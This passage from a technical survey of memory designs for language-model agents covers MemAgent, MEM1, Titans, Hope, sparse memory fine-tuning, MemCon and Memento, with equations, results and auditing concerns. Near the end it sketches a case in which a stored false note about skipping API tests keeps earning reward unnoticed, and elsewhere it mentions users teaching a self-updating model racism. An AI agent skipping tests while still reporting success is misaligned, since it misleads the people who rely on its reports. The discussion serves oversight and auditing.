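A hypothetical second set of documents that differs only in giving Heron to the Lisbon team shows why. If the model drops the line in both cases, $m(3)$ is the same. Segment 3 is the same too, so $m(4) = f(m(3), x(3))$ is the same, and so on up to $m(11)$, from which the model answers. The model must therefore give the same answer for both sets (or, if it samples, the same probability for each answer), although the correct answers differ. This holds for any $f$, so a better model at segments 3 to 10 would not help. The fact can come back only if a later segment repeats it. *CrystalMem* (Wu and Huang, 2026) proves a related result for external stores, where a deleted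 entry returns only if the agent's input supplies it again.

Yu and colleagues document a case in which the model had to name the younger brother of a guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of the cartoon *Adventure Time*. At segment 143, the model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother. It recorded this in its memory as not directly relevant, and a later rewrite dropped it. At segment 215, the model read that Doyle-Murray was a guest star, but its memory no longer contained his brother's name.

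Such failures don't seem to dominate the trained system's results. When Yu and colleagues put one group of key facts at the start of the document and the other at the end, the 14B model scored 2.8 points higher on average than with random placement. Training evidently taught the model to guess quite well which facts it would need.

The available remedies rely on text kept outside the fixed memory. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) saves earlier versions of the memory and lets the model search them. That could have recovered Bill Murray's name, which was in the memory at segment 143, but not the name of Heron's owner, which was never there. *MemReread* (2026) has the model reread the document, which would work in both cases. However, an agent can't do this with command output that wasn't saved.

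### MEM1: rewriting notes between searches

MemAgent reads a document that is already complete, whereas many agents decide what to read next. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies overwriting to an agent that searches for information. At each turn, the agent writes an internal state, which combines notes with reasoning about the next step, and then issues a search query. When the results arrive, it writes a new state and query, and the software deletes the old state, the old query and the results.

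Questions in existing datasets rarely need more than two searches, so Zhou and colleagues bundled several questions into one task and gave a point for each correct answer. They used PPO to train a 7B model on bundles of two questions, then tested it on bundles of up to 16. The table compares it with an untrained model twice its size that keeps its whole history in context.

| Questions per task | Correct, MEM1 | Correct, Qwen2.5-14B | Peak tokens, MEM1 | Peak tokens, Qwen2.5-14B |
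|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 640 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 801 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 1,040 | 3,840 |

In the last row, MEM1 answered only 12% of the 16 questions correctly, although Zhou and colleagues present the result as a 3.5-fold improvement in performance. Going from eight questions to 16 added an average of 0.1 correct answers and almost no running time, which suggests that the agent stopped at about the same point both times. The larger model may also have had more correct answers than its score shows, because a response with the wrong number of answers scored zero.

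MEM1's peak context grew by more than half between the first row and the last. The design limits how many states, queries and search results the context can hold, but does not fix the length of the state. The state stays nearly constant in size because the model learned to keep it that way, whereas MemAgent's software enforces a limit.

Zhou and colleagues found that keeping the history still helped on single questions. Search-R1, which keeps it and was trained specifically on such questions, scored 44.5% to MEM1's 40.5%, but its peak context was about twice as large. Reinforcement learning also mattered more for MEM1 than for Memory-R1, where imitation came close to matching it. A version of MEM1 trained to imitate GPT-4o answered, on average, 0.43 out of two questions correctly, and none out of 16.

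### Four blocks instead of one

An agent with a fixed-length memory can fail because it never records a fact or because it records the fact and later loses it. Li and colleagues measured these failures separately, using MemAgent's procedure without reinforcement learning. Their capture rate is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears in memory at some point. Their retention rate is the share of those questions for which the answer is still in memory at the end. Capture stayed roughly stable as documents grew, but retention fell to 26.5% at 896,000 tokens, which requires about 180 rewrites.

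Even a small risk at each rewrite can compound into a loss this large. If a fact survives each rewrite with probability $s$, and the rewrites are independent, it survives $k$ rewrites with probability $s^k$. With $s = 0.985$ and $k = 90$, this is about 0.26, so a model that preserved each fact 98.5% of the time at each rewrite would lose about three quarters of the facts it found halfway through.

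Li and colleagues reduced how often each note is rewritten. They split the 4,096-token memory into four blocks, and after each segment the model rewrites only the least recently updated block. Each block is then rewritten about 45 times instead of 180. Without any training, this raised retention to 74.0% and accuracy from 21.6% to 49.7%. Accuracy was lower, at 45.3%, when the model chose which block to rewrite. Sixteen smaller blocks retained 96.3% of captured answers but gave lower accuracy than eight (51.6% against 55.5%), probably because each block could hold less.

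The blocks can still lose facts. In one test, the model had to say where Mary was. At step 74 it correctly noted in its third block that Mary had moved to the hallway, but called the information unreliable. When it rewrote that block again at step 78, it dropped the hallway. MemAgent's own trained model, with a single block of 1,024 tokens, scored 75.8% at the same length, so training still seems to achieve more than the blocks do. Li and colleagues leave combining training with blocks to future work.

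### What the limit guarantees

A fixed length keeps the amount of compute predictable and the memory short enough for a person to read in a few minutes. But the final memory doesn't show what the model dropped along the way. To find out, an auditor would need a log of every earlier version, and that log grows with the input. For a document of 3.5 million tokens, it would hold up to 700 versions of 1,024 tokens each, or about a fifth of the document's length.

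The limit also doesn't make the notes accurate. In another case from Yu and colleagues, the model was asked where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. By segment 289, the memory was full of facts about unrelated companies. The model noted that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai, but the next rewrite put the company at the end of the list, where the limit cut the entry off mid-sentence. The memory later contained a line placing "the company's" headquarters in Faridabad without naming the company, and the model applied it to Tata. When the model then read that Warrier had worked for Tata, it concluded that his employer was based in Faridabad, and someone reading only the memory would have had no reason to doubt this.

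Neither MemAgent nor MEM1 is designed to learn across tasks. MemAgent starts each question with an empty memory, and MEM1 keeps its state only until the current task ends. As with AtomMem, only the skill of taking notes carries over to new tasks.

A fixed-size memory can still support longer-term adaptation. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) tests a small trained network that carries a fixed-size summary of its experience and overwrites it at regular intervals. On tasks eight times longer than those in training, the network readapted when the hidden task changed, while networks with growing memories got worse. However, its summary is not readable text, and it learned specifically what to keep at each rewrite, whereas MemAgent's training rewards it for keeping only what the current question needs.

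## Titans and Hope: memory held in weights that change during use

MemAgent keeps its memory as text notes of a fixed length. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, also fixes the size of the memory but stores it as numbers, in the weights of a small neural network inside a language model. This network keeps training while the model reads.

The larger model handles recent text with attention, which compares each token directly with earlier ones. The small network has to hold what attention no longer covers. For each token $x_t$, two fixed matrices produce a key $k_t$ (what to look under) and a value $v_t$ (what to find there). The network $\mathcal{M}$ should return the value when it receives the key, so its error is

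$$\ell(\mathcal{M}; x_t) = \lVert \mathcal{M}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2.$$

The gradient of this error gives the direction in which to change each weight. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the network's guess is far from the value. The update is

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t.$$

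$\theta_t$ sets how strongly the new token changes the weights. The momentum term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries part of the last change forward, so text that follows a surprising event also affects the memory. The decay $\alpha_t$ shrinks the old weights, which erases some of what they stored. The model learns to compute all three settings from the current token during ordinary training, before release. To recall something, it passes a query through the network without changing the weights.

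### One update with a single weight

Suppose the memory is a single weight $w = 0.5$ that returns $wk$ for a key $k$, and the previous change was $S = 0.2$. A token arrives with $k = 1$ and $v = 2$. The memory returns 0.5, and the gradient is $2k(wk - v) = -3$. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\theta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$,

$$S = 0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.4, \qquad w = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.85.$$

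The memory now returns 0.85 for this key, which is closer to 2. If the next token matches the memory's prediction exactly, the gradient is zero, but momentum still adds 0.2 and the weight becomes $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.2 = 0.965$.

The first step also raised the memory's answer for $k = 2$, a key that the text never mentioned, from 1.0 to 1.7. A real memory has many weights and can keep keys further apart, but the keys still share those weights. The decay also acts on the whole network, so the model can't use it to drop one association and keep the rest.

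### What Titans can and can't recall

Behrouz and colleagues compared models of up to 760 million parameters. On common-sense reasoning tests, the largest Titans models averaged 52.5, compared with 48.6 for a Transformer (the standard design, built on attention) and 51.4 for the best competing model that combined attention with a compressed memory. In a test of finding a single item hidden in 16,000 tokens, Titans succeeded 95.2% of the time, while three competing models that compress the text into a fixed-size state never did. Removing the decay term, which lets the memory module forget, lowered the module's long-context score from 92.7 to 85.6.

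In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Titans because the original came without code. Adding the memory raised its ranking score on a film recommendation task from 0.34 to 0.44, though BERT4Rec, an established recommendation model, did slightly better. They then froze everything except the memory and trained it on news articles for 50 passes. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place and slowly got worse with more training. They suspect that the frozen matrices produced keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their version also fell short of the original's forecasting results, so this is weak evidence against full-size Titans, but it suggests that updating the memory alone may not teach a model much.

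The memory is also temporary. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops the design further, says that learning typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared. An agent built on Titans might recall Monday's Redis failure hundreds of thousands of tokens later in the same session, but in a new session the following Monday it would start from the original weights unless someone had saved the changed ones. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies this kind of memory to offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns from recorded attempts.

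### Hope: weights that change at different rates

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. An ordinary Transformer has only the two extremes of speed. Its attention responds to every token, while its feedforward layers, which store much of what it learned in training, never change during use.

Their design, Hope, fills the gap with a chain of feedforward blocks. Block $\ell$ collects changes over $C^{(\ell)}$ tokens and then applies them together:

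$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_i - \begin{cases} \sum_{t=i-C^{(\ell)}}^{i} \eta_t \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(\ell)}_t; x_t) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C^{(\ell)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With intervals of 512 and 2,048 tokens, for example, a text of 8,192 tokens changes the fast block 16 times and the slow block four times. If new text overwrites something in the fast block, the slow block may still hold it. Hope puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain, and that memory also changes how it forms its keys and values as it reads.

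The next table uses results from *Nested Learning*. The Titans and Hope models in the table have no attention, so everything they recall must come from their compressed memories.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning, 1.3B parameters | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding one number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Finding a line by its key among similar lines, 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
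| Recalling details from a text (FDA dataset) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Hope leads on reasoning but trails far behind on exact recall, although *Nested Learning* describes it as closing the gap with Transformers. A second version keeps attention and adds the chain of blocks. It scored 60.8 on the keyed lines, about the same as the Transformer. An agent that has to recall the exact port number of a Redis server would therefore still need attention or a written note.

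After fine-tuning on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through a long document, Hope kept its accuracy up to 10 million tokens, while Titans' accuracy fell quickly after one million. Without that fine-tuning, the small models, including Hope, can do much worse.

The experiment closest to continual learning used Llama 3 models with some of Hope's blocks added. The models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in their context. The ordinary model lost most of its ability when it learned the two in sequence. The version with three extra memory levels almost matched the ordinary model's results on each language separately. This supports the idea of updating memory at several speeds, but the results come from Hope's designers, and the learning took place within a context. They also write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited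 capacity has to forget to take in anything new.

Memory that updates at several speeds can also be stored outside the weights. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) adapts Hope's levels but implements the medium-term and long-term ones as two limited caches of prompts and responses, which a person can read.

### Changing a few slots for each fact

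Sparse memory fine-tuning makes lasting changes to a model's weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta replaced one of the 22 feedforward layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million memory slots, each holding a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches, retrieves 32 slots in each, and combines their values.

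To teach the model a fact, they wrote 64 paraphrases of it and counted which slots the model used to read them. Changing all of those slots still caused forgetting, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore ranked the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that favours words common in one document and rare elsewhere:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

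Here $c(i)$ counts how often the paraphrases use slot $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of batches of general text, out of $|B| = 1000$, that also use it. Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 general batches. Its score is zero, because $\log 1 = 0$. It ranks below a slot that accounts for only 0.5% of the lookups but appears in just nine general batches, which scores about 0.023. Training then changes only the values of the 500 top-ranked slots.

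The test taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one after another, and used a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions, to measure how much earlier knowledge the model lost. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning, trains small matrices added to a frozen model.

| Method | What changes | Fall in NaturalQuestions F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 89% |
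| LoRA | Small matrices that affect every token | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 500 of a million slots for each fact | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. However, the large percentages describe the loss of a small amount of knowledge, because the starting score on NaturalQuestions was low. In an appendix, settings that barely changed the ordinary model scored about 0.14 out of 1.

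The methods also used different optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues chose the best optimizer for each method, and report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same one. With the sparse method's optimizer, the strongest LoRA run lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score, but it reached 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method.

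In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model. They replaced three of its trained layers with memory layers, which they had to retrain on general instructions before the model worked properly again. The sparse updates then damaged earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning did. But full fine-tuning learned little of the new material in the time allowed, which makes it a weak comparison, and they ran no LoRA baseline. They also tested a different way of ranking slots, which helped on one set of questions and slightly increased forgetting on another. The basic result has therefore held up in a second model, but the best choice of slots seems to depend on the data.

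### Fixed size, no entries

All these memories stay within a memory budget because their size doesn't grow as the model learns more facts. But a fixed size doesn't protect earlier knowledge. Full fine-tuning, which added no weights, erased most of the model's NaturalQuestions score.

Fixing the number of weights also doesn't let an auditor see what they contain. In the one-weight example, countless sequences of tokens could have produced 0.965. Sparse slots are easier to trace. Lin and colleagues found 169 slots that the question about the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* (Vienna) shared with all its paraphrases, and changing 25 slots was enough to teach the answer. Someone who already knows which fact to look for can therefore find roughly where it is stored. But there is no list of learned facts to search. Lin and colleagues also didn't test deletion, and resetting the 25 slots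 could damage other facts that use them.

A model's weights can also be edited directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, describe ROME, which rewrites a single factual association in the middle layers, and MEMIT, which extends this to tens of thousands of facts. They warn that repeated edits readily affect facts that nobody meant to change, and they recommend trying external memory first and keeping any edits to the weights small. To check whether an edit has removed a fact, a tester still has to ask many differently worded questions, whereas in a text store the tester can search for the entry and any copies of it.

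### Checkpoints and regression tests

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and restoring it undoes every later change exactly. With sparse updates, the copy can be limited to the old values of the slots that change. For 500 slots, that is 512,000 numbers, or about one megabyte at two bytes each, so a system could log every update and reverse the latest one.

An older mistake is harder to undo. Suppose a model has learned 100 facts and number 37 turns out to be false. Later updates may have changed the same slots, and those updates were calculated from weights that already included fact 37. The clean fix is to return to the checkpoint before fact 37 and teach the 63 later facts again. That requires the text of those facts, so undoing old mistakes this way means keeping a text log that grows as the model learns.

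In a regression test, a model answers the same questions before and after an update to show whether it has lost anything. NaturalQuestions could serve as one, and it would have exposed the damage from full fine-tuning if the tester had compared the model with a fixed reference version. A test of a single update would probably have missed the damage, because an 89% loss spread evenly over 1,000 updates removes only about 0.2% of the remaining score each time.

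Zhang and colleagues propose combining such measures: conditions that an update must meet, gradual release, monitoring during use, rollback, and a certificate that records each change. This approach suits sparse fine-tuning, where each fact is a separate update that a gate can accept or refuse. It suits Titans less well because Titans changes its memory as it reads, and nobody can run a test suite between one stretch of text and the next. The practical place for a gate is at the end of a session, before anyone saves the changed weights.

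Predictability is another reason for companies to keep weights frozen. Gabe Goodhart, who leads open AI architecture at IBM, told the company's own publication that developers build trust on weights that stay the same: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that learns from each user could behave differently for each one, and developers could learn little about the other copies by testing one.

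### Does continual learning need new weights?

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, collects public statements about how hard continual learning is. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence from language models a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast several months later. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

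None of the four is quoted as saying that the weights must change. They disagree about how hard the problem is and how soon someone will solve it, and Amodei's quoted remark doesn't describe his evidence. The article itself defines learning as a change in a model's weights, and compares a model with notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Under that definition, notes can never count as learning. If continual learning instead means improving across tasks without forgetting, notes count whenever they produce that improvement, and experiments can test whether they do.

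The best argument for holding memory in weights is that it may suit skills better than search does. Lin and colleagues accept that search is the natural solution for facts, but doubt that it would suit reasoning and coding, where it is harder to know what to retrieve. A programmer who has fixed hundreds of bugs doesn't look up each old one to fix the next. Memory-R1 and AgeMem lend this some support, since they carry a skill from one task to the next in their weights, although they learned it in training, before use. Yet Lin and colleagues tested their own method only on facts, where they concede that text does well.

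Others doubt that continual learning matters so much. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in the same article that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that language models could transform the world even without continual learning. Frozen weights also protect a model from its users. As Transformer points out, people could easily teach a model racism if it updated itself on their feedback. A malicious note can do harm too, but it is easier to remove than a change to the weights.

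The 2026 work doesn't settle the matter. Goyal and colleagues confirmed that sparse updates reduce forgetting, but they tested a model with half a billion parameters on question answering. A direct test would give the same agent the same series of coding tasks, once with notes and once with weight updates, and measure how much it improved and what it forgot.

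## MemCon: a small learned controller around a frozen model

An agent can also learn to use its memory without training the language model. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCon, a small program between an agent and its memory store. As the agent works, the program decides whether to search the store, how much to fetch, and whether to merge or prune entries, using a table of numbers that it updates after every task. The table needed at most 2,808 values on one benchmark, whereas Memory-R1 trained a model with billions of parameters for a similar job.

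The store can be any existing system that saves and retrieves entries. The main experiments use G-Memory, which links records of past tasks in a graph and derives short rules, called insights, from them.

### Eight features and six operations

MemCon reduces the agent's situation to eight features, and treats two moments with the same eight values as the same state.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
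| Type of goal | For example, heating an object or cleaning one |
| Progress | Fewer than 8 steps, 8 to 17, or 18 and more |
| Stuck | Whether the agent has just repeated an action |
| Objects held | 0, 1, or 2 and more |
| Places visited | In groups of three, up to 12 and more |
| Size of the store | In groups of ten, up to 50 and more |
| Plan available | Whether there is a saved plan for this type of goal |
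| Experience | The first 15 tasks, or later ones |

MemCon has six operations. RETRIEVE fetches entries, in one of four amounts. PLANINJECT adds the plan from an earlier success, with specific details generalised (for example, "shelf 3" becomes any shelf). RE-RETRIEVE searches again with a different query, which may help an agent that is stuck. CONSOLIDATE and FORGET call whatever merging and pruning functions the store has, and NOOP skips memory for that step. Counting the four RETRIEVE amounts separately gives nine possible actions.

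After each task, the controller receives a reward:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] - 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{failure}] + 0.3 \cdot \max(0,\, 1 - T/30)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the agent took, out of a maximum of 30 on the interactive tasks. A success after 12 steps gets a reward of 1.18, and a failure after all 30 gets −0.5.

### Weighing a proven action against an untried one

Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to choose between the one that has paid best so far and others they have hardly tried. In a contextual bandit, the player also sees some information before each choice, and the best machine may depend on it. In MemCon, the nine actions are the machines and the eight features are the information.

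MemCon chooses with the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions that it has rarely tried:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(\phi, a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\phi)}{N_a(\phi)}}\, \right]$$

$Q(\phi, a)$ is the value in the table for action $a$ in state $\phi$. $N(\phi)$ is the number of decisions made in that state, $N_a(\phi)$ is the number that chose $a$, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. An untried action gets an infinite bonus, so in each new state the controller tries every action once before repeating any. Hand-set starting values, from 0.5 for RETRIEVE to −0.2 for NOOP, determine the order of these first tries.

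The numbers in this example are invented, except for $c = 1.4$, the setting for GPT-4.1-mini. The controller has been in the same state 60 times.

| Action | Times tried | Value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLANINJECT | 24 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| RETRIEVE, medium amount | 12 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| FORGET | 2 | −0.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

If the other six actions each total less than 1.80, the controller picks FORGET, even though it has the lowest value of the three. It does so because FORGET has been tried only twice, so its value is still uncertain. Trying an uncertain action is harmless when the action is an extra search, but pruning may permanently lose an entry. The rule doesn't account for this difference.

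When the task ends, the controller updates every action it took:

$$Q(\phi, a) \leftarrow Q(\phi, a) + \alpha\left[\gamma^{k} r - Q(\phi, a)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of memory decisions that came later in the same task, so late decisions get more of the credit or blame. With GPT-4.1-mini, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose five more decisions follow the pruning and the agent succeeds after 12 steps. The discounted reward is $0.9^5 \times 1.18 \approx 0.70$, and the new value of FORGET is

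$$-0.20 + 0.15 \times (0.70 + 0.20) \approx -0.07.$$

The value rises whether or not the pruning had anything to do with the success. As with AgeMem, only repetition can separate the two.

Each update keeps 85% of the old value, so after ten more updates a result has only about a fifth of its original influence. This helps the controller adapt as the store changes. Standard UCB guarantees that the total loss from wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices made, but this assumes stable rewards. Jiang and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover MemCon.

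A table also keeps separate estimates for each state, so experience with a store of 29 entries doesn't improve its estimates for a store of 30. Other controllers avoid this by estimating an action's value as a weighted sum of features, a method called LinUCB. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) uses 16 features to choose which kind of evidence, if any, to put in a coding agent's prompt. The controller in *LIMBO* (2026) takes less than half a millisecond per task. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) uses a contextual bandit that can choose not to add any memory to a debugging session.

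### Results on six benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues tested MemCon on three sets of interactive tasks (ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and PDDL planning puzzles) and three sets of questions (TriviaQA, WebWalkerQA and GAIA, whose questions require tools and web searches). They ran each set with three agent frameworks and three models, for a total of 54 combinations. Both the store and the table carried over from each task to the next, so these experiments test learning across tasks, unlike those on Memory-R1 and AtomMem.

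With GPT-4.1-mini, the average scores over the six benchmarks were as follows.

| Framework | No memory | G-Memory alone | G-Memory with MemCon | Input tokens saved by MemCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 35.4 | 39.0 | 42.6 | 10.9% |
| LangGraph | 34.3 | 40.8 | 43.4 | 11.0% |
| Microsoft Agent-Framework | 33.5 | 39.5 | 43.7 | 24.1% |

The controller therefore raised the same store's scores by 2.6 to 4.2 points while using fewer tokens. Across all three models, it came first or tied for first in 44 of the 54 combinations. Some gains are tiny, though. On GAIA with Lobster, MemCon answered two more questions out of 165 than G-Memory alone. About three quarters of the 24.1% reduction in tokens came from the planning puzzles. In two of the three frameworks, agents with no memory used even fewer tokens.

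Several of the figures are also hard to reconcile. A success rate on 100 tasks has to be a whole-number percentage, but the planning scores with GPT-4.1-mini include 33.3% and 28.3%, which would fit 60 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Lobster, MemCon scored 81.6% on the 100 ScienceWorld tasks, while every rival's score is a whole number. Jiang and colleagues give averages over five runs with different task orders, and all 12 averages match the single-run scores to the last decimal. These may be clerical errors, but until someone explains them, the small differences in scores deserve little weight.

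### How much of the gain was learned

In a component test on ALFWorld, G-Memory alone solved 80 of 134 tasks. Adding the learned table raised this to 87, and the full system solved 91. The additional four came from the saved plans and a hand-written rule requiring the agent to finish with one object before starting on the next. On GAIA, the table accounted for the whole gain.

The starting values also mattered. With all of them set to zero, MemCon solved 86 of the ALFWorld tasks instead of 91, so nearly half of its improvement over G-Memory came from people's initial guesses about which operations are useful. The zero-start version also did worse than G-Memory alone at first, solving 10 of the first 30 tasks against 13, and for an agent that learns during use, such early failures happen on real work.

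Because the controller is separate from the store, researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. Jiang and colleagues put MemCon around five different stores, and it raised ALFWorld scores by 4.5 to 8.2 points. But it couldn't make up for a poor store. The weakest one reached only 37.3% with MemCon, while G-Memory scored 59.7% without it.

In another comparison, the store stayed fixed and a language model controlled access to it, as in MemGPT. This version scored 63.4% and used 58,000 input tokens per task, while MemCon scored 67.9% and used 39,000.

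### Late rewards and missing features

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that maintenance earns no credit for helping later tasks. If FORGET removes a misleading entry at the end of one task and the next task succeeds as a result, FORGET's value doesn't change. In their test on a sequence of 400 tasks, the controller solved 64% of the last hundred with maintenance and 56% without it, and maintenance left 176 insights in the store instead of 398. A version that passed credit across tasks solved 65%.

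Maintenance evidently helped even without the missing credit, perhaps because a cleaner memory store also improves the remaining steps of the current task. But the experiment measured average success, so it can't show whether pruning removed a rarely needed safety instruction.

The other limit is that five of the eight features never changed in the question-answering tests, because a trivia question involves no objects to hold or rooms to visit. The only features that varied were the size of the store, whether a plan was available, and whether the controller was past its fifteenth task, so a question about a spreadsheet and one about a painting could produce identical inputs. When Jiang and colleagues substituted features such as the type of answer and the number of tool calls, the GAIA score rose from 22.4% to 23.6%, or two more correct answers. The original results are therefore weak evidence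 on whether the controller adapts to different questions.

### Memento: learning which past case to retrieve

MemCon learns how much to retrieve but leaves the ranking of entries to the store. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns the ranking. Its agent researches questions on the web, using one frozen model to plan and another to carry out the plan. After each task, the agent saves a case consisting of the task, the plan and whether the attempt succeeded. It appends every case by a fixed rule, so the store keeps growing.

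The learned part is a small neural network that estimates $Q(s, c)$, the probability that the agent will succeed at task $s$ if it sees case $c$. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -r \log Q(s,c) - (1-r)\log\left(1 - Q(s,c)\right),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the network estimates 0.8 and the agent succeeds, the loss is 0.22. If the agent fails, the loss is 1.61, so a confident mistake changes the network more. The agent then retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. In a test of different numbers of cases, four gave the best results, slightly better than 32.

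The table shows accuracy over five rounds on a collection of research questions.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | 78.7 | 84.5 |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| Cases chosen by the learned network | 80.5 | 85.4 |

The version without cases improved even more than the version with them, although Zhou and colleagues present the rising scores as evidence of learning from memory. In both rounds, learned selection was less than a point better than selection by similarity. The transfer test is better evidence that the cases help, because cases collected on four sets of questions raised scores on three other sets by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

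The successor system, *Memento-Skills* (2026), stores skills (instructions with code) and lets a language model rewrite them after failures. The system tests each rewrite with a generated test and rolls back any that fail. Training the skill selector raised the success rate only from 79% to 80%. Rewriting skills and creating new ones raised accuracy on held-out GAIA questions from 52.3% to 66.0%. In this system, changing the stored skills helped far more than improving how they were selected.

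### Meta's memory agent: deciding when to interrupt

An agent can have a fact in its context and still fail to act on it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural state decay in *Remember When It Matters*. Their system at Meta adds a second language model, the memory agent, which monitors the acting agent. In their experiments, the memory agent ran at every step and saw the last eight messages. It can record its private view of progress, save a fact, save the outcome of an attempt, or delete an entry. It then either adds a short reminder to the acting agent's next prompt or leaves the prompt unchanged.

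In one test, an airline customer claimed Gold status, but the records listed him as a regular member. Working alone, the agent granted him compensation based on his claim. When the memory agent was running, it sent the agent a reminder to rely on the records.

The main version involves no training. Its memory agent is Claude Opus 4.6 with a prompt. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 37.6% to 45.9%. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting agent, the rate rose only from 43.5% to 45.9%.

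It is less clear that memory caused the improvement. On 278 customer-service tasks, Sonnet alone solved 153, and the full system solved 170 in the component test. A version that had to give a reminder at every step solved 171. A version with no memory bank, in which Opus gave advice based on recent messages, solved 169. Much of the gain could therefore come from having a stronger model advise the agent. The best evidence for the full design is from the 50 airline tasks, where it solved 39, compared with 36 for constant reminders and 31 without the memory bank.

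Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller memory agent, Qwen3.5-27B, by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, while keeping the acting model frozen. The untrained memory agent slightly lowered the acting agent's average reward, but after training it helped the agent solve 35 of 85 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 32. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the related question of when a remembered intention should lead to action.

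The systems learn different decisions:

| System | What training or feedback changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MemCon | The value of each memory operation in each state, during use | The language model and the store's own functions |
| Memento | The estimate of which past case will help, during use | The language models and the rule for writing cases |
| Meta's main version | Nothing | Both language models and the prompts |
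| Meta's trained version | The memory agent's weights, before use | The acting model |

### What an auditor can look up

MemCon's table, unlike a trained language model, lets an auditor see why the controller made any past choice by recalculating the nine totals from the state, the values and the counts. In the invented example, the calculation shows that the controller pruned the store because it had rarely tried pruning, not because pruning had worked well. A developer could also block FORGET in certain states with one line of code, or undo a bad week of learning by restoring an old copy of the table.

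An auditor can use MemCon's table to explain a past decision only if someone has kept the old copies. MemCon saves the table to a single file every five updates, and the values in the latest version may differ from those used for a choice made a month ago. The auditor would need a log of the state, values and counts at the time of each decision.

Even a complete log wouldn't cover the content of the entries, and none of MemCon's eight features depends on whether an entry is true. Suppose the store contains the earlier false note about skipping the API tests. If the reward doesn't depend on running the tests, tasks still count as successes, and the value of RETRIEVE goes up each time the note appears, so the table would show no sign of a problem. Memento's network is more specific because it scores individual cases, but it predicts success and doesn't check accuracy.

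The table also doesn't show what a maintenance operation did. It has a value for FORGET as a whole, but the store's own pruning function decides which entries to remove. To find out whether and when a particular instruction disappeared, an auditor needs the store to keep a separate record of every entry it adds, changes or deletes.

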